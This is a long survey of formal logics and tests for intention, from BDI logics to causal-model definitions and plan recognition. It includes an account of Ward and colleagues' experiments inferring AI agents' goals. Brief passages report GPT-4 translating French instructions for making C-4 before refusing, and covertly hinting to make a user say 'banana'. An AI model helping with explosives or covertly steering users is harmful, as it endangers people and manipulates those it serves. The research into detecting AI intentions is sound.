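In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent intends whatever is true in all her intention worlds. If φ is true in all of them, so is everything φ entails, and all four principles follow. The logic blocks only the inference from intending something to intending what one believes will follow from it. Strong realism allows the patient to have intention worlds that match no world she believes possible, and in one of these the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. She therefore does not intend the pain, even though she is sure it will come. This is the right answer, but it is hard to say what the extra world represents, since she is not planning on a painless filling. And if painless fillings were impossible, the logic would imply that she intends the pain.

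Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack, in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993), gave up the idea that an agent intends whatever is true in all her intention worlds. In effect, their agent has a list of intentions, each represented by a set of worlds. She intends φ only if one of the sets on the list is exactly the set of worlds in which φ is true. The patient's list includes the set of worlds in which she has the filling. The set of worlds in which she is in pain is different, because it includes some where she stubs her toe and never goes to the dentist. That set is not on her list, so she does not intend to be in pain.

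Two propositions that are true in the same worlds correspond to the same set, so whoever intends one must intend the other. The condition also blocks good inferences as well as bad ones. For example, Ana's list may include skiing at both resorts without including skiing at Chamonix.

Beddor and Goldstein recover Ana's inference by relating intentions to the practical question of what to do. They represent this question as a *decision problem*, which divides a range of worlds into cells, one for each course of action the agent is considering. The agent intends φ if φ is true in every world compatible with her intentions and the worlds in the range where φ is true make up one or more whole cells. If Ana is choosing among resorts, the worlds in the range where she skis at Chamonix make up one or more whole cells, so she intends to ski there.

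Suppose the patient is deciding whether to book an appointment and whether to have the filling. Booking and having the filling each correspond to some of her cells. If she might be in pain whatever she does, being in pain does not correspond to any of her cells, so she does not intend it.

Two further constraints ensure that she intends the means. Every world compatible with her intentions must be compatible with her beliefs, and if her decision problem includes an action, it must also include whatever she believes to be a necessary means to it. So if she intends the filling and believes that she has to book first, she intends to book. Beddor and Goldstein don't require her decision problem to include the effects she believes an action will have. They argue that a person can consider only a limited number of possibilities, and that thinking about the means makes success more likely, while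 thinking about the side effects does not.

Their solution depends on the range of worlds, which they leave open. Suppose the range consists of the worlds compatible with the patient's beliefs, and she is certain that she will be in pain if and only if she has the filling. The pain and the filling then occur in the same worlds, so they correspond to the same cells, and she intends both.

Beddor and Goldstein themselves raise another difficulty. A reflective drinker considers the hangover as well as the drinking, so the hangover becomes part of her decision problem, but she does not seem to intend it any more than a thoughtless drinker does. One remedy they sketch is to keep only the acts that the agent believes would help cause what she desires. This excludes the patient's pain from what she intends, however long she has thought about it. The explanation then depends on what she wants and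 what she thinks will bring it about, rather than on the question she is asking.

In the second version of the theory, the subject matter of φ must also match that of the decision problem. "The tooth is filled" is logically equivalent to "the tooth is filled, and it either rains or does not rain", but only the longer sentence is partly about rain, so the patient can intend one without the other. Khaitovich and Özgün object that the theory still assigns the same subject matter to simple sentences that are true in the same worlds.

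They illustrate the objection with a ticket clerk at a station with two platforms, each with one train an hour. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), and the clerk looks for it in a pile of 48. The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00 but is not thinking about platforms or times, so Khaitovich and Özgün hold that the clerk does not intend to sell a ticket for a train that leaves at 13:00.

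### The argument from control

Khaitovich and Özgün's main argument against closure under equivalence is that people can intend only what they believe they control. Suppose everyone in a monarchy must pay tax, and the monarch always spends the money on official ceremonies. A citizen intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble. She knows that "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are true in exactly the same worlds. Yet she may intend to pay without intending that the money be spent on ceremonies, because she controls whether she pays but cannot make the monarch spend the money on something else.

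The argument depends on what "control" means. If it means being able to bring something about or prevent it, the citizen controls both the payment of her taxes and the monarch's spending of them, because the monarch cannot spend taxes that she doesn't pay. Khaitovich and Özgün point to a stricter account, on which an agent controls an outcome only if her actions are central to explaining why it happens. The citizen's decision explains why her taxes are paid, but she doesn't control the spending on this account, because the monarch's habits explain where the money goes.

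On this account, the argument works for the tax case but not obviously for the dentist case, because the patient's decision to go seems to explain her pain about as well as it explains her filling. Beddor and Goldstein suggest that a drinker may be able to control whether she gets a hangover and still not intend to get one. Lack of control may be one reason people do not intend everything they foresee, but it cannot be the only one.

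Khaitovich and Özgün also describe a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. They hold that he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance but does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance, although the two are equivalent. This example is less persuasive, because it seems more natural to say that he intends to have the treatment and hopes that it works.

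In their logic, an agent intends φ if it meets two conditions:

- φ is true in every world in which her intentions are fulfilled.
- φ helps to solve the decision problem she faces.

The second condition resembles Beddor and Goldstein's, but it treats decision problems as basic items in the model rather than as ways of dividing up worlds. A function *s* specifies which problems each sentence helps to solve, and problems can combine into larger ones. For the citizen, let *a* be the problem of what to do about her tax bill, *b* the problem of how to fund ceremonies, and *c* their combination. Paying her taxes helps to solve *a* and *c*. Having them spent on ceremonies helps to solve *b* and *c*. She faces only *a*, so she intends to pay but does not intend the spending.

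This theory is hyperintensional, meaning that it can distinguish between sentences that are true in all the same worlds. None of the four closure principles holds in it. Khaitovich and Özgün replace them with a restricted rule that an agent who intends φ intends ψ if φ necessarily implies ψ and ψ also helps to solve her problem. They prove that their axioms are sound and complete.

The weakness is that the modeler can choose *s* almost freely for simple sentences. To tell whether the dentist's patient intends the pain, an observer must first know whether it helps solve her problem, which the logic provides no way to determine. If the modeler includes pain because the patient has thought hard about it, and fillings always hurt, the restricted rule implies that she intends the pain.

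### Whether intentions combine

If someone intends to cook tonight and intends to see a film tomorrow, it may seem to follow that she intends to do both. Philosophers call this principle agglomeration, and Khaitovich and Özgün include it among their axioms:

Intend φ ∧ Intend ψ ↔ Intend(φ ∧ ψ)

Beddor and Goldstein also want intentions to combine. If each intention had its own decision problem, nothing would guarantee this, so they give the agent a single problem whose cells specify, say, both tonight's dinner and tomorrow's lunch. They argue that a rational agent has to fit her intentions together, since what she plans for dinner may limit what she can plan for lunch.

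A critic cited by Khaitovich and Özgün objects that agglomeration pushes people towards "one enormous compound intention", which is implausible and might keep them from satisfying their desires. A bounded agent also has reason to resist agglomeration because it makes decision problems larger. If she is choosing among 16 dinners, 16 lunches and 10 films, a single decision problem has 2,560 cells, whereas three separate problems have 42 in total. Khaitovich and Özgün note that the principle also has defenders, and leave a fuller analysis for later. In Konolige and Pollack's theory, intentions need not combine, because an agent may have φ and ψ on her list without having φ ∧ ψ.

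Whether intentions combine affects which ones an observer may attribute. If they do, the observer has to agree with Bratman that his video-game player does not intend to hit one target while also intending to hit the other. Khaitovich and Özgün's logic requires at least one world that fulfils the combined intention, and there is no world in which she hits both targets. If intentions do not combine, the observer can attribute both intentions to her without contradiction.

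### A test with guaranteed effects

These logics do not explain how an observer could discover which decision problem an agent faces. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin by asking whether the agent would still have acted if the effect had been guaranteed, which is easier to investigate. If the agent would not have, the agent intended the effect.

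They describe the situation with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations stating how each variable depends on others. The agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and utilities to outcomes, and they assume she chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For the patient, *A* is 1 if she goes to the dentist and 0 if she stays at home. *M* is 1 if her tooth is mended, and *P* is 1 if she is in pain. The equations are *M* = *A* and *P* = *A*. If a mended tooth is worth 10, pain is worth −2, and having neither is worth 0, then going is worth 8 and staying at home is worth 0.

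The observer now asks what staying at home would be worth if certain effects of going were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed effects | Value of staying at home | Value of going | Is going still better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| Pain | −2 | 8 | Yes |
| Mended tooth | 10 | 8 | No |
| Mended tooth and pain | 8 | 8 | No |

She would have no reason to go to the dentist if her tooth were going to be mended anyway, but she would still go if the pain were going to happen anyway. Guaranteeing both effects also removes the point of going, but only because of the tooth. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count an effect as intended only if it belongs to a *minimal* set, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough to remove the point of the act. Since the mended tooth is enough by itself, the set containing both the tooth and the pain is not minimal, so she intends the mended tooth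 and not the pain.

In general, an agent intends to affect the variables in *O* by doing *a* if there is a set *O*′ containing *O* such that

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with *O*′ fixed as it would be under *a*)

and no smaller part of *O*′ satisfies this condition. EU is expected utility, and the maximum is over the alternatives *a*′ with which the observer compares *a*.

The definition uses sets because an agent may have several reasons for acting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. A test that guaranteed only one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. Guaranteeing both deaths removes his reason to plant the bomb, while guaranteeing just one does not, so under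 the definition he intends both.

In the patient's model, the tooth is mended in exactly the cases in which she is in pain, but the test still distinguishes the two effects because the observer can imagine one without the other. The test therefore does not obey closure under necessary equivalence. The observer cannot separate the effects this way for the taxpayer as described. To guarantee that her *paid* taxes are spent on ceremonies, the observer would have to guarantee that they are paid, and then she would have no reason to pay them. The test would therefore wrongly imply that she intends the spending. The observer could avoid this by using a different effect, such as the monarch's having enough money for ceremonies, since that money might come from someone else.

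### What the observer has to choose

The result of the test depends on which alternatives the observer considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or not worked at all. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working at −1, so the job he takes is worth 7 to him.

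If the man's alternative is not to work at all, the observer has to guarantee both the money and his girlfriend's admiration to remove his reason for taking the job, so he intends both. If the alternative is the other job, guaranteeing her admiration is enough, because the other job would then be worth 9, so he intends only to impress her. To choose between these descriptions, the observer needs to know which options the man considered. If he filters options as Bratman's planners do, he may never have considered the other job.

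What counts as intended also depends on the observer's choice of variables. Suppose the observer of the dentist's patient adds a variable for the drilling, which both mends the tooth and causes the pain. If the drilling were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 8, the same as going. The patient therefore intends the drilling as a means, but still does not intend the pain. If the observer instead used a single variable for "painful drilling", the patient would intend that.

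Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in a version of the trolley case. An agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five other people. If the model uses separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. They suggest using a single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. An observer would have to know how the agent thinks about the collision before applying the test.

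Another of their examples shows that the test can find the intended means but not the end. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying has a utility of −1 for her, but it will earn her good grades, worth 10, which will get her a job, also worth 10. If the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too and have no reason to study. The grades alone therefore form a minimal set, so under the test she intends the grades but not the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, but an observer would need to recognise that the model lacked one.

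### Guarantees in particular circumstances

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) keep the basic idea but change how it picks out the intended outcome. They are concerned with the intention *with which* someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from acting intentionally and from intention for the future, which is the main subject of Cohen and Levesque's theory.

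Once Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner establish which variable an agent intends to affect, they take the intended outcome to be the best one she considers possible. A surgeon who operates on a dangerous cancer therefore intends the patient's recovery, even if the patient dies. But the best outcome may be one that the agent cannot influence.

Ward and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends videos to keep a user watching. The algorithm gets its highest score when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot cause this. On the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues instead guarantee an outcome only in particular circumstances, and require the set of circumstances to be minimal as well.

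Suppose the patient's filling works only half the time. Going to the dentist is then worth ½ × 10 − 2 = 3. If her tooth were sure to mend in exactly the cases where the filling would have worked, staying at home would be worth 5 and she would not go. She therefore intends the repair in those cases. In any cases where the tooth would heal without treatment, she does not intend the healing, because going makes no difference to it.

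Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in her own model of the world, her decision causes it. They also prove that the outcome must lie on a causal path from her decision to something that affects her utility. The second condition rules out some side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and the fire destroys Alice's car, he does not intend to destroy the car, because its destruction makes no difference to his utility. The condition does not rule out the patient's pain, which does affect her utility, so the observer still has to compare the values in that case.

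The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes side effects that the agent regards as almost certain. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft indirectly intends to kill the passengers, even if he would be glad for them to survive. The patient also intends her pain in this indirect sense.

### Observing whether behaviour changes

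Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, because an observer who already knew an agent's utilities would have little need to infer its goals. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. The agent intended the outcome if its behaviour changes and the outcome belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that produces the change when guaranteed. For example, the observer could tell the patient that her tooth will be mended whether or not she keeps her appointment, and see whether she cancels it.

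They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on utilities under two conditions. The agent must choose the best policy whatever the observer changes, and it must prefer its original policy to an alternative only when the original is strictly better. The proof is easy to follow for the patient:

1. Suppose she cancels when the mended tooth is guaranteed. Going is worth as much as before, because the guarantee only supplies what going would have achieved.
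2. Since she chooses the best option, staying at home must now be at least as good as going. By the definition based on utilities, she intended the mended tooth.
3. Conversely, suppose she intended it. Then guaranteeing it makes staying at home at least as good as going.
4. If staying at home is better, she cancels. If the two are equally good, she cancels by the second condition.

Under the behavioural definition, a thermostat would count as intending to warm a room, because it stops heating a room that is guaranteed to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents.

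They applied it to two agents that earlier researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained with the coin always at the right end of the level. When researchers put a coin in front of this agent, it still went to the end. The other agent had trained with coins in many places, and it no longer headed for the end when a coin was in front of it.

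Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin. They acknowledge that the evidence about the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for going to the end. It might still have been one of several reasons. To rule this out, an observer would have to guarantee the coin together with each combination of other outcomes. With ten outcomes, there are 1,023 combinations to try.

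Ward and colleagues also ran demonstrations with GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

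In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, which shows that mentioning a fruit was not enough to make it stop. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and then moved on to "banana" when that worked. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means to making the user say "banana".

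These are single conversations, so they do not show how often GPT-4 would have responded in the same way. A language model may also word the same advice differently each time, so Ward and colleagues count a change in behaviour only if the meaning differs. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a more systematic way to make this comparison. The method classifies an observed action by its meaning, estimates which kind of action the model would have produced in a different situation, and then generates specific wording.

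Other researchers have looked for different evidence of intention. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for agents whose actions have uncertain results, and a measure of their agency. He uses both to assess whether an autonomous system that has caused harm acted intentionally. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes measuring "functional intentionality" to hold AI systems accountable.

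It is less clear whether a learning agent must have beliefs to have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition under which someone intends a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A model-free agent learns which actions lead to reward without learning a model of their consequences. Its reward might count as a desire and its tendency to repeat successful actions as a belief, but the paper concedes that this may stretch the notion of belief too far. Such an agent can pass the behavioural test, which does not require it to represent the outcome.

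### When the agent does not notice the guarantee

The behavioural test can fail when the agent and the observer have different models of the situation. Suppose the observer arranges a painless home treatment that is certain to mend the patient's tooth, and writes to tell her. She does not open the letter, so she goes to the dentist as planned. The guarantee has not changed her behaviour, so by the test she did not go to have her tooth mended, which is plainly wrong. The definition based on her own beliefs and utilities gives the right answer, because as far as she knows nothing guarantees that her tooth will be mended.

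If she booked the appointment last week and now treats the matter as settled, she may read the letter without asking whether it makes the visit unnecessary. Bratman's planners resist reconsideration in this way, so this test can miss their intentions. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem in their mathematics by letting the agent choose a new policy for each change the observer makes. An observer of a real agent could come closer to this by announcing the guarantee before the agent makes any plans.

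A guarantee can also change behaviour for reasons other than intention. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since it stopped helping once he said he already knew.

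Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-4's change in behaviour. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend him to learn how to make it. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have intended to teach him. We cannot tell from its replies alone which explanation is right. A further check would be to mention C-4 without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee that he already knew would not be what had changed its behaviour.

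To tell whether an agent missed a guarantee or disregarded it, an observer needs evidence about what the agent took in. The observer can ask a person, and with a language model can also intervene on the process that leads to its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests whether changing agents' written reasoning or internal activations affects what they do in a simple grid world. An observer could use the same method to insert the information that an outcome is guaranteed. If the agent then changed course, but had not when the information was only in its surroundings, it had probably missed the guarantee the first time.

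## Inferring goals from actions and plans

Most observers see only part of what someone does and have to work out why. They can't test a guess by, for example, promising the dentist's patient a mended tooth and seeing whether she cancels her appointment. The logics of intention work in the other direction, from an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions to what she will attempt, keep or give up. An observer can validly reverse a few of their rules, but no valid inference leads from an action to the intention behind it.

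### What an observer can deduce

If *p* implies *q* and *q* is false, then *p* is false. Rao and Georgeff's axiom that an agent attempts whatever she intends to do now, Intend does(*e*) → does(*e*), therefore gives the observer

¬does(*e*) → ¬Intend does(*e*)

A traveller who stands on the hotel steps without trying to move does not intend to take a step at that moment. She may still intend to leave in five minutes, since the axiom concerns only the next moment.

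Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal lets an observer infer something about an agent's beliefs when she drops such a goal. Suppose an observer knows that the traveller had a persistent goal of crossing to the island, with the relevance condition that her friend is there, and that she has now dropped it. By definition, she must have come to believe that she had crossed, that she would never cross, or that her friend was away. If she is still on the quay and knows it, she does not believe that she has crossed, so she must believe that she will never cross or that her friend is away.

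As with Singh's hopes for Kohl, the observer has difficulty knowing that the goal was persistent. A traveller who turns back may have wanted a boat trip only briefly. The observer must also be sure that she has dropped the goal and not just gone to look for another boat.

| What the observer knows | What follows | Source of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| She does not attempt *e* | She did not intend to do *e* at that moment | The axiom linking intention to action |
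| She has dropped a persistent goal | She came to believe it achieved, impossible or no longer relevant | The definition of a persistent goal |
| She intends an option | She believes that she has it | The two compatibility axioms |
| She believes that φ will never be true | She does not choose that φ come true | Realism |
| *e* has just happened | She believes that it has | The axiom on awareness of events |

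To draw three of these inferences, the observer would already have to know something about the agent's mind. Only the inferences about *e* start from behaviour alone, and they yield little. The awareness axiom lets the observer infer a belief from an event, but only the belief that the event occurred.

No axiom leads from does(*e*) to Intend does(*e*), because it would make every accident intentional, such as knocking over a lamp with an elbow. Rao and Georgeff do describe a special agent who does only what she intends, and the inference is valid for her. But it shows only that she intended the basic action. An observer who sees her step towards the harbour can infer that she intended to take that step, but not whether she wants to catch the ferry, visit the fish market or get some air.

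### Abduction

To get from the step to the ferry, the observer has to find a hypothesis that would explain what she sees. Logicians call this abduction. Sindlar, Dastani and Meyer (2011), in *Programming Mental State Abduction*, give a common definition. A hypothesis *H* explains an observation *O*, given a background theory Θ, when

- Θ and *H* together imply *O*, but neither does so alone;
- *H* is consistent with Θ;
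- no weaker hypothesis would do the same job.

Suppose the theory is that rain makes the grass wet and that sprinklers do too. If the grass is wet, "it rained" and "the sprinklers were on" are both explanations. "It rained and the sprinklers were on" is not, because either one alone is enough. An observer who then learns that it rained no longer needs the sprinklers to explain the wet grass. New information can therefore remove a conclusion reached by abduction, but never one reached by deduction.

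Whether an observer can deduce something about a plan or only abduce it depends on how she records her knowledge of the plan. *Knowledge About Planning* (Horton and Hirst, 1993) compares two ways of recording that a PhD involves courses, a qualifying exam and a thesis.

| Rule | What she can deduce | What she can abduce |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a PhD implies doing all three steps | The steps, from the PhD | The PhD, from any one step |
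| Doing all three steps implies getting a PhD | The PhD, from all the steps | The steps, from the PhD |

An observer who sees someone taking courses cannot use the rule in the bottom row to infer that the goal is a PhD by either route alone, because she has not seen the other steps. She needs the rule in the top row, and she must use it in the unsafe direction.

Neither form suits every action. Passing an exemption exam is enough to get credit for a course but is not the only way. Meeting a breadth requirement is necessary for a science degree but is not enough. The two forms also allow different gaps in the observer's knowledge. If an action implies its steps, she can leave out a step she does not know about, but she must list every alternative way of doing the action. If the steps imply the action, she can leave out an alternative, but she must list every step of each one she includes.

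Reversing rules gives an observer too many hypotheses. Kautz objects that earlier plan-recognition systems reversed rules freely and generated "staggering numbers of possible plans". For example, almost any errand might begin with a walk to the harbour, so the observer needs a reason to prefer some explanations to others.

### The fewest plans that cover the observations

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed that an observer should prefer the explanation that uses the fewest plans. She begins with a library of top-level actions, which are things people do for their own sake, and the steps each one involves. She then proceeds as follows:

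1. She assumes that the library is complete, so that every step she sees belongs to some top-level action in it.
2. For each observed step, she lists the top-level actions that include it.
3. She finds the smallest collections of top-level actions that together account for all the steps.
4. She concludes whatever is true on every one of these collections.

A small library shows how this works.

| Top-level action | Steps |
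|---|---|
| Visit a friend on the island | Buy flowers, go to the harbour, board a boat |
| Go fishing | Buy bait, go to the harbour, board a boat |
| Visit a patient | Buy flowers, go to the hospital |

If the observer sees the person only walk to the harbour, either the island visit or the fishing trip would explain it. She cannot choose between them, but she can conclude that the person will board a boat. Being able to make predictions before settling on one explanation is an advantage of the method. If she has also seen the person buy flowers, the island visit explains both observations, while the fishing trip would need a hospital visit to explain the flowers. She therefore concludes that the person is going to see a friend.

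The observer deduces these conclusions from her assumptions, so any mistake lies in the assumptions. Preferring explanations with fewer plans ignores how common each plan is. If the person fishes every evening and visits a patient every week, two errands may be more likely than one trip to the island. Bratman's planners coordinate several plans at once, so an observer should expect people to combine errands.

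A plan library's completeness is also hard to guarantee. In a dialogue that Horton and Hirst describe, Ann asks where Computer Science 104 is taught. Bob tells her the room and adds that the class is full, and Ann replies that she teaches it. Bob correctly inferred that she planned to go to the classroom, but wrongly inferred that she was going there to take the course. If his plan library contained only students' reasons for going to a classroom, he could not have found the right plan, however carefully he counted plans.

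In another example, two people are baking. Ann has reached the flour when Bob asks what they should do with the eggs, and she says they go in at the end. Bob meant that they should put the eggs in the fridge. His reply corrects her, but an observer who only watches cannot count on being corrected.

### Plans that rest on a mistake

Researchers studying plan recognition in conversation used to assume that the actor and the observer agree about how actions work. *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (Pollack, 1986) drops this assumption. Suppose someone wants to know how her friend Kathy is feeling and plans to ring the hospital, unaware that Kathy has gone home. The caller has a plan even though it will fail. Pollack concludes that to have a plan is to have certain beliefs and intentions, whether or not the plan would work.

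On her definition, an agent has a plan to do β by doing certain acts if he

- believes that he can perform each act, that performing them will amount to doing β, and that each has a role in the plan;
- intends to perform each act, to do so as a way of doing β, and for each to have its role.

Pollack limits her model to simple plans, in which each act *generates* the next. One act generates another if the agent does the second just by doing the first, as when an agent deletes a message by typing a command. The model excludes acts that only prepare for another act.

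Her main example is a computer user who wants to prevent Tom from reading his mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. The observer attributes to the user the beliefs that he can set the permissions this way and that doing so will keep Tom out. The observer then compares these beliefs with her own.

| Where she disagrees | Her verdict on the plan | A helpful reply |
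|---|---|---|
| He cannot set the permissions that way | It contains an act he cannot perform | Explain this, and suggest a password-protected directory |
| Setting them would not keep Tom out | It is ill-formed | Give the command, but warn him that Tom can still read the file |
| Nowhere | It is valid | Give the command |

An observer who assumed that the user shared her beliefs could not make sense of an ill-formed plan. Because she knows that the permissions would not stop Tom, she would have no rule connecting the user's request to his goal.

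Pollack also distinguishes a mistaken plan from one that an observer cannot understand. If someone says he wants to talk to Kathy and so needs to know how to stand on his head, the observer can attribute to him the belief that a headstand will help him talk to her, but has no idea why he would believe it. "Huh?" is a reasonable reply, and Pollack calls such a question incoherent. To find the question coherent, the observer must attribute a further belief that explains the puzzling one.

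Two of her rules supply these further beliefs. Suppose the observer believes that Tom is the system manager, and that restricting a file to a group keeps out anyone who is neither in the group nor the system manager.

- She may attribute her own belief about permissions to the user. He must then think that Tom is not the system manager, so she tells him who Tom is.
- She may attribute the same belief with one of its conditions missing. He then does not know that system managers can read every file, so she tells him that.

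If she thinks the user knows that Tom is on the faculty, neither rule gives her an explanation and the question is incoherent, because restricting a file to the faculty would not keep him out.

Both rules can explain the same question, so its wording doesn't show which mistake the user has made. A respondent can cover both possibilities by mentioning both facts. But an observer who wants to predict what the user will do next needs to know which mistake it was, because a user who doesn't know Tom's job will react differently to a staff list from one who doesn't know about system managers. Pollack built a demonstration program, SPIRIT, that answered a few questions of this kind. It shows that a machine can apply the rules, but not how often they would identify the right mistake.

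Konolige and Pollack's *Ascribing Plans to Agents* later made the choice between explanations part of the theory. An observer compares the arguments for competing explanations, can state why she prefers one, and can withdraw it when a better argument appears. Horton and Hirst report that by 1990 Pollack was describing a plan as a set of attitudes towards a structured object. The observer has to recover both the attitudes and the object, because two people may have the same sequence of actions in mind while one intends it and the other is only considering it.

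### Working back from an agent's program

An agent's goals are easier to infer when the observer knows the rules that produced its behaviour. In a computer game, for example, one character may have access to another's program but not to its current beliefs and goals. Sindlar, Dastani and colleagues introduced a method for this case in *Mental State Abduction of BDI-Based Agents* (2008) and turned it into a logic program in a 2011 paper.

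A rule in such an agent has the form

*n* : γ ← β | π

where *n* is the rule's number. An agent with goal γ that believes β may adopt plan π. It seems natural to read this as "γ and β imply π", but that would be false, since an agent that is busy with one plan does not start another. Sindlar and colleagues therefore reverse the arrow: if the agent has applied rule *n*, then it had goal γ, believed β and adopted plan π. The observer abduces the rule and deduces the goal and belief from it.

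They illustrate the method with a game character that has two rules:

| Goal | Required belief | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| See a film | A film is playing | Enter the mall; withdraw cash if it believes it has none; watch the film |
| Have a book | There is a good book, or no film is playing | Enter the mall; withdraw cash if it believes it has none; buy the book |

The observer first works out every sequence of visible actions that each plan could produce. She then keeps the rules whose plans could produce a sequence that starts with the actions she has seen.

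When the character enters the mall, both rules still fit. It may want a film and believe that one is playing, or it may want a book and believe that there is a good one or that no film is playing, or both. If it goes straight to watch the film, only the film rule fits. The observer can also conclude that the character believed it had cash when it entered, since otherwise it would have gone to get some.

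If it withdraws cash instead, she still cannot tell which goal it has, but she can infer that it believed it had no cash, because it must have believed this under both rules. With people, the situation is usually the opposite, and an observer often has a fair idea of the goal but has to guess at the beliefs.

Sindlar and colleagues prove that the logic program finds exactly the pairs of goals and beliefs that their original definition allows. The result depends on their assumption that the observer knows every rule that could account for the behaviour. They also assume that the agent carries out one plan at a time. The 2011 program requires the observer to see every action, although the 2008 method also covered observations with gaps. People meet none of these conditions, and the method does not rank the explanations that remain.

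### Plan recognition as planning

Writing a library of plans by hand takes a lot of work, and the observer can't recognize any plan the library's author forgot. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the library with a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The observer supplies the starting situation, the available actions with their effects and costs, and a list of possible goals. The planner then works out what someone with each goal would do.

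In their 2009 version, a goal explains the observations if at least one cheapest plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order. To test this, the observer compares two costs:

1. the lowest cost of achieving the goal *G*;
2. the lowest cost of achieving *G* with a plan that includes the observed actions.

*G* stays on the list if the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions has the same cost as the lowest-cost plan overall, and comes off if its cost is higher. In one example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and the lowest-cost plan for each word has a cost of 14. Only "tray" still has a plan with a cost of 14 that includes the observed moves, so the agent must be spelling "tray".

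On navigation problems, the exact test took more than half an hour on average, while two approximate methods took about a second or less. When the observations included at least 30% of the agent's actions, both approximations picked out the same goals as the exact test. They did less well on the block-stacking problems, where many words share letters and therefore moves.

Speed was not the main weakness. The test assumes a perfectly efficient agent, so a single detour can eliminate every goal, including the true one. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. Let *c*(*G*, *O*) be the lowest cost of achieving *G* with a plan that complies with the observations *O*, and *c*(*G*, not *O*) the lowest cost with a plan that does not. The difference is

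Δ = *c*(*G*, *O*) − *c*(*G*, not *O*)

and the probability of the observations, given the goal, is

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

When complying is cheaper, Δ is negative and the observations are likely. When it costs more, they are unlikely but not impossible. β is a positive number that fixes how strongly the agent favours cheaper plans. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

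P(*G* | *O*) ∝ P(*O* | *G*) P(*G*)

Suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals, A and B, and β is 1.

| Goal | Cost of complying | Cost of not complying | Δ | P(*O* \| *G*) | P(*G* \| *O*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The last two columns match only because the likelihoods happen to add up to 1. The 2009 test would have eliminated B, because complying with the observations raises its cost from 7 to 9, but here B still has a probability of about one in eight.

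This answer depends on the observer's prior and on β. If she had initially thought B nine times as likely as A, the probability of A would end at only 0.45. If β were 0.1, describing an agent who hardly cares about cost, the probability of A would rise only from 0.50 to 0.55. β is part of the observer's planner model, her assumption about how an agent turns goals and beliefs into actions, and the formula does not determine its value for a given agent.

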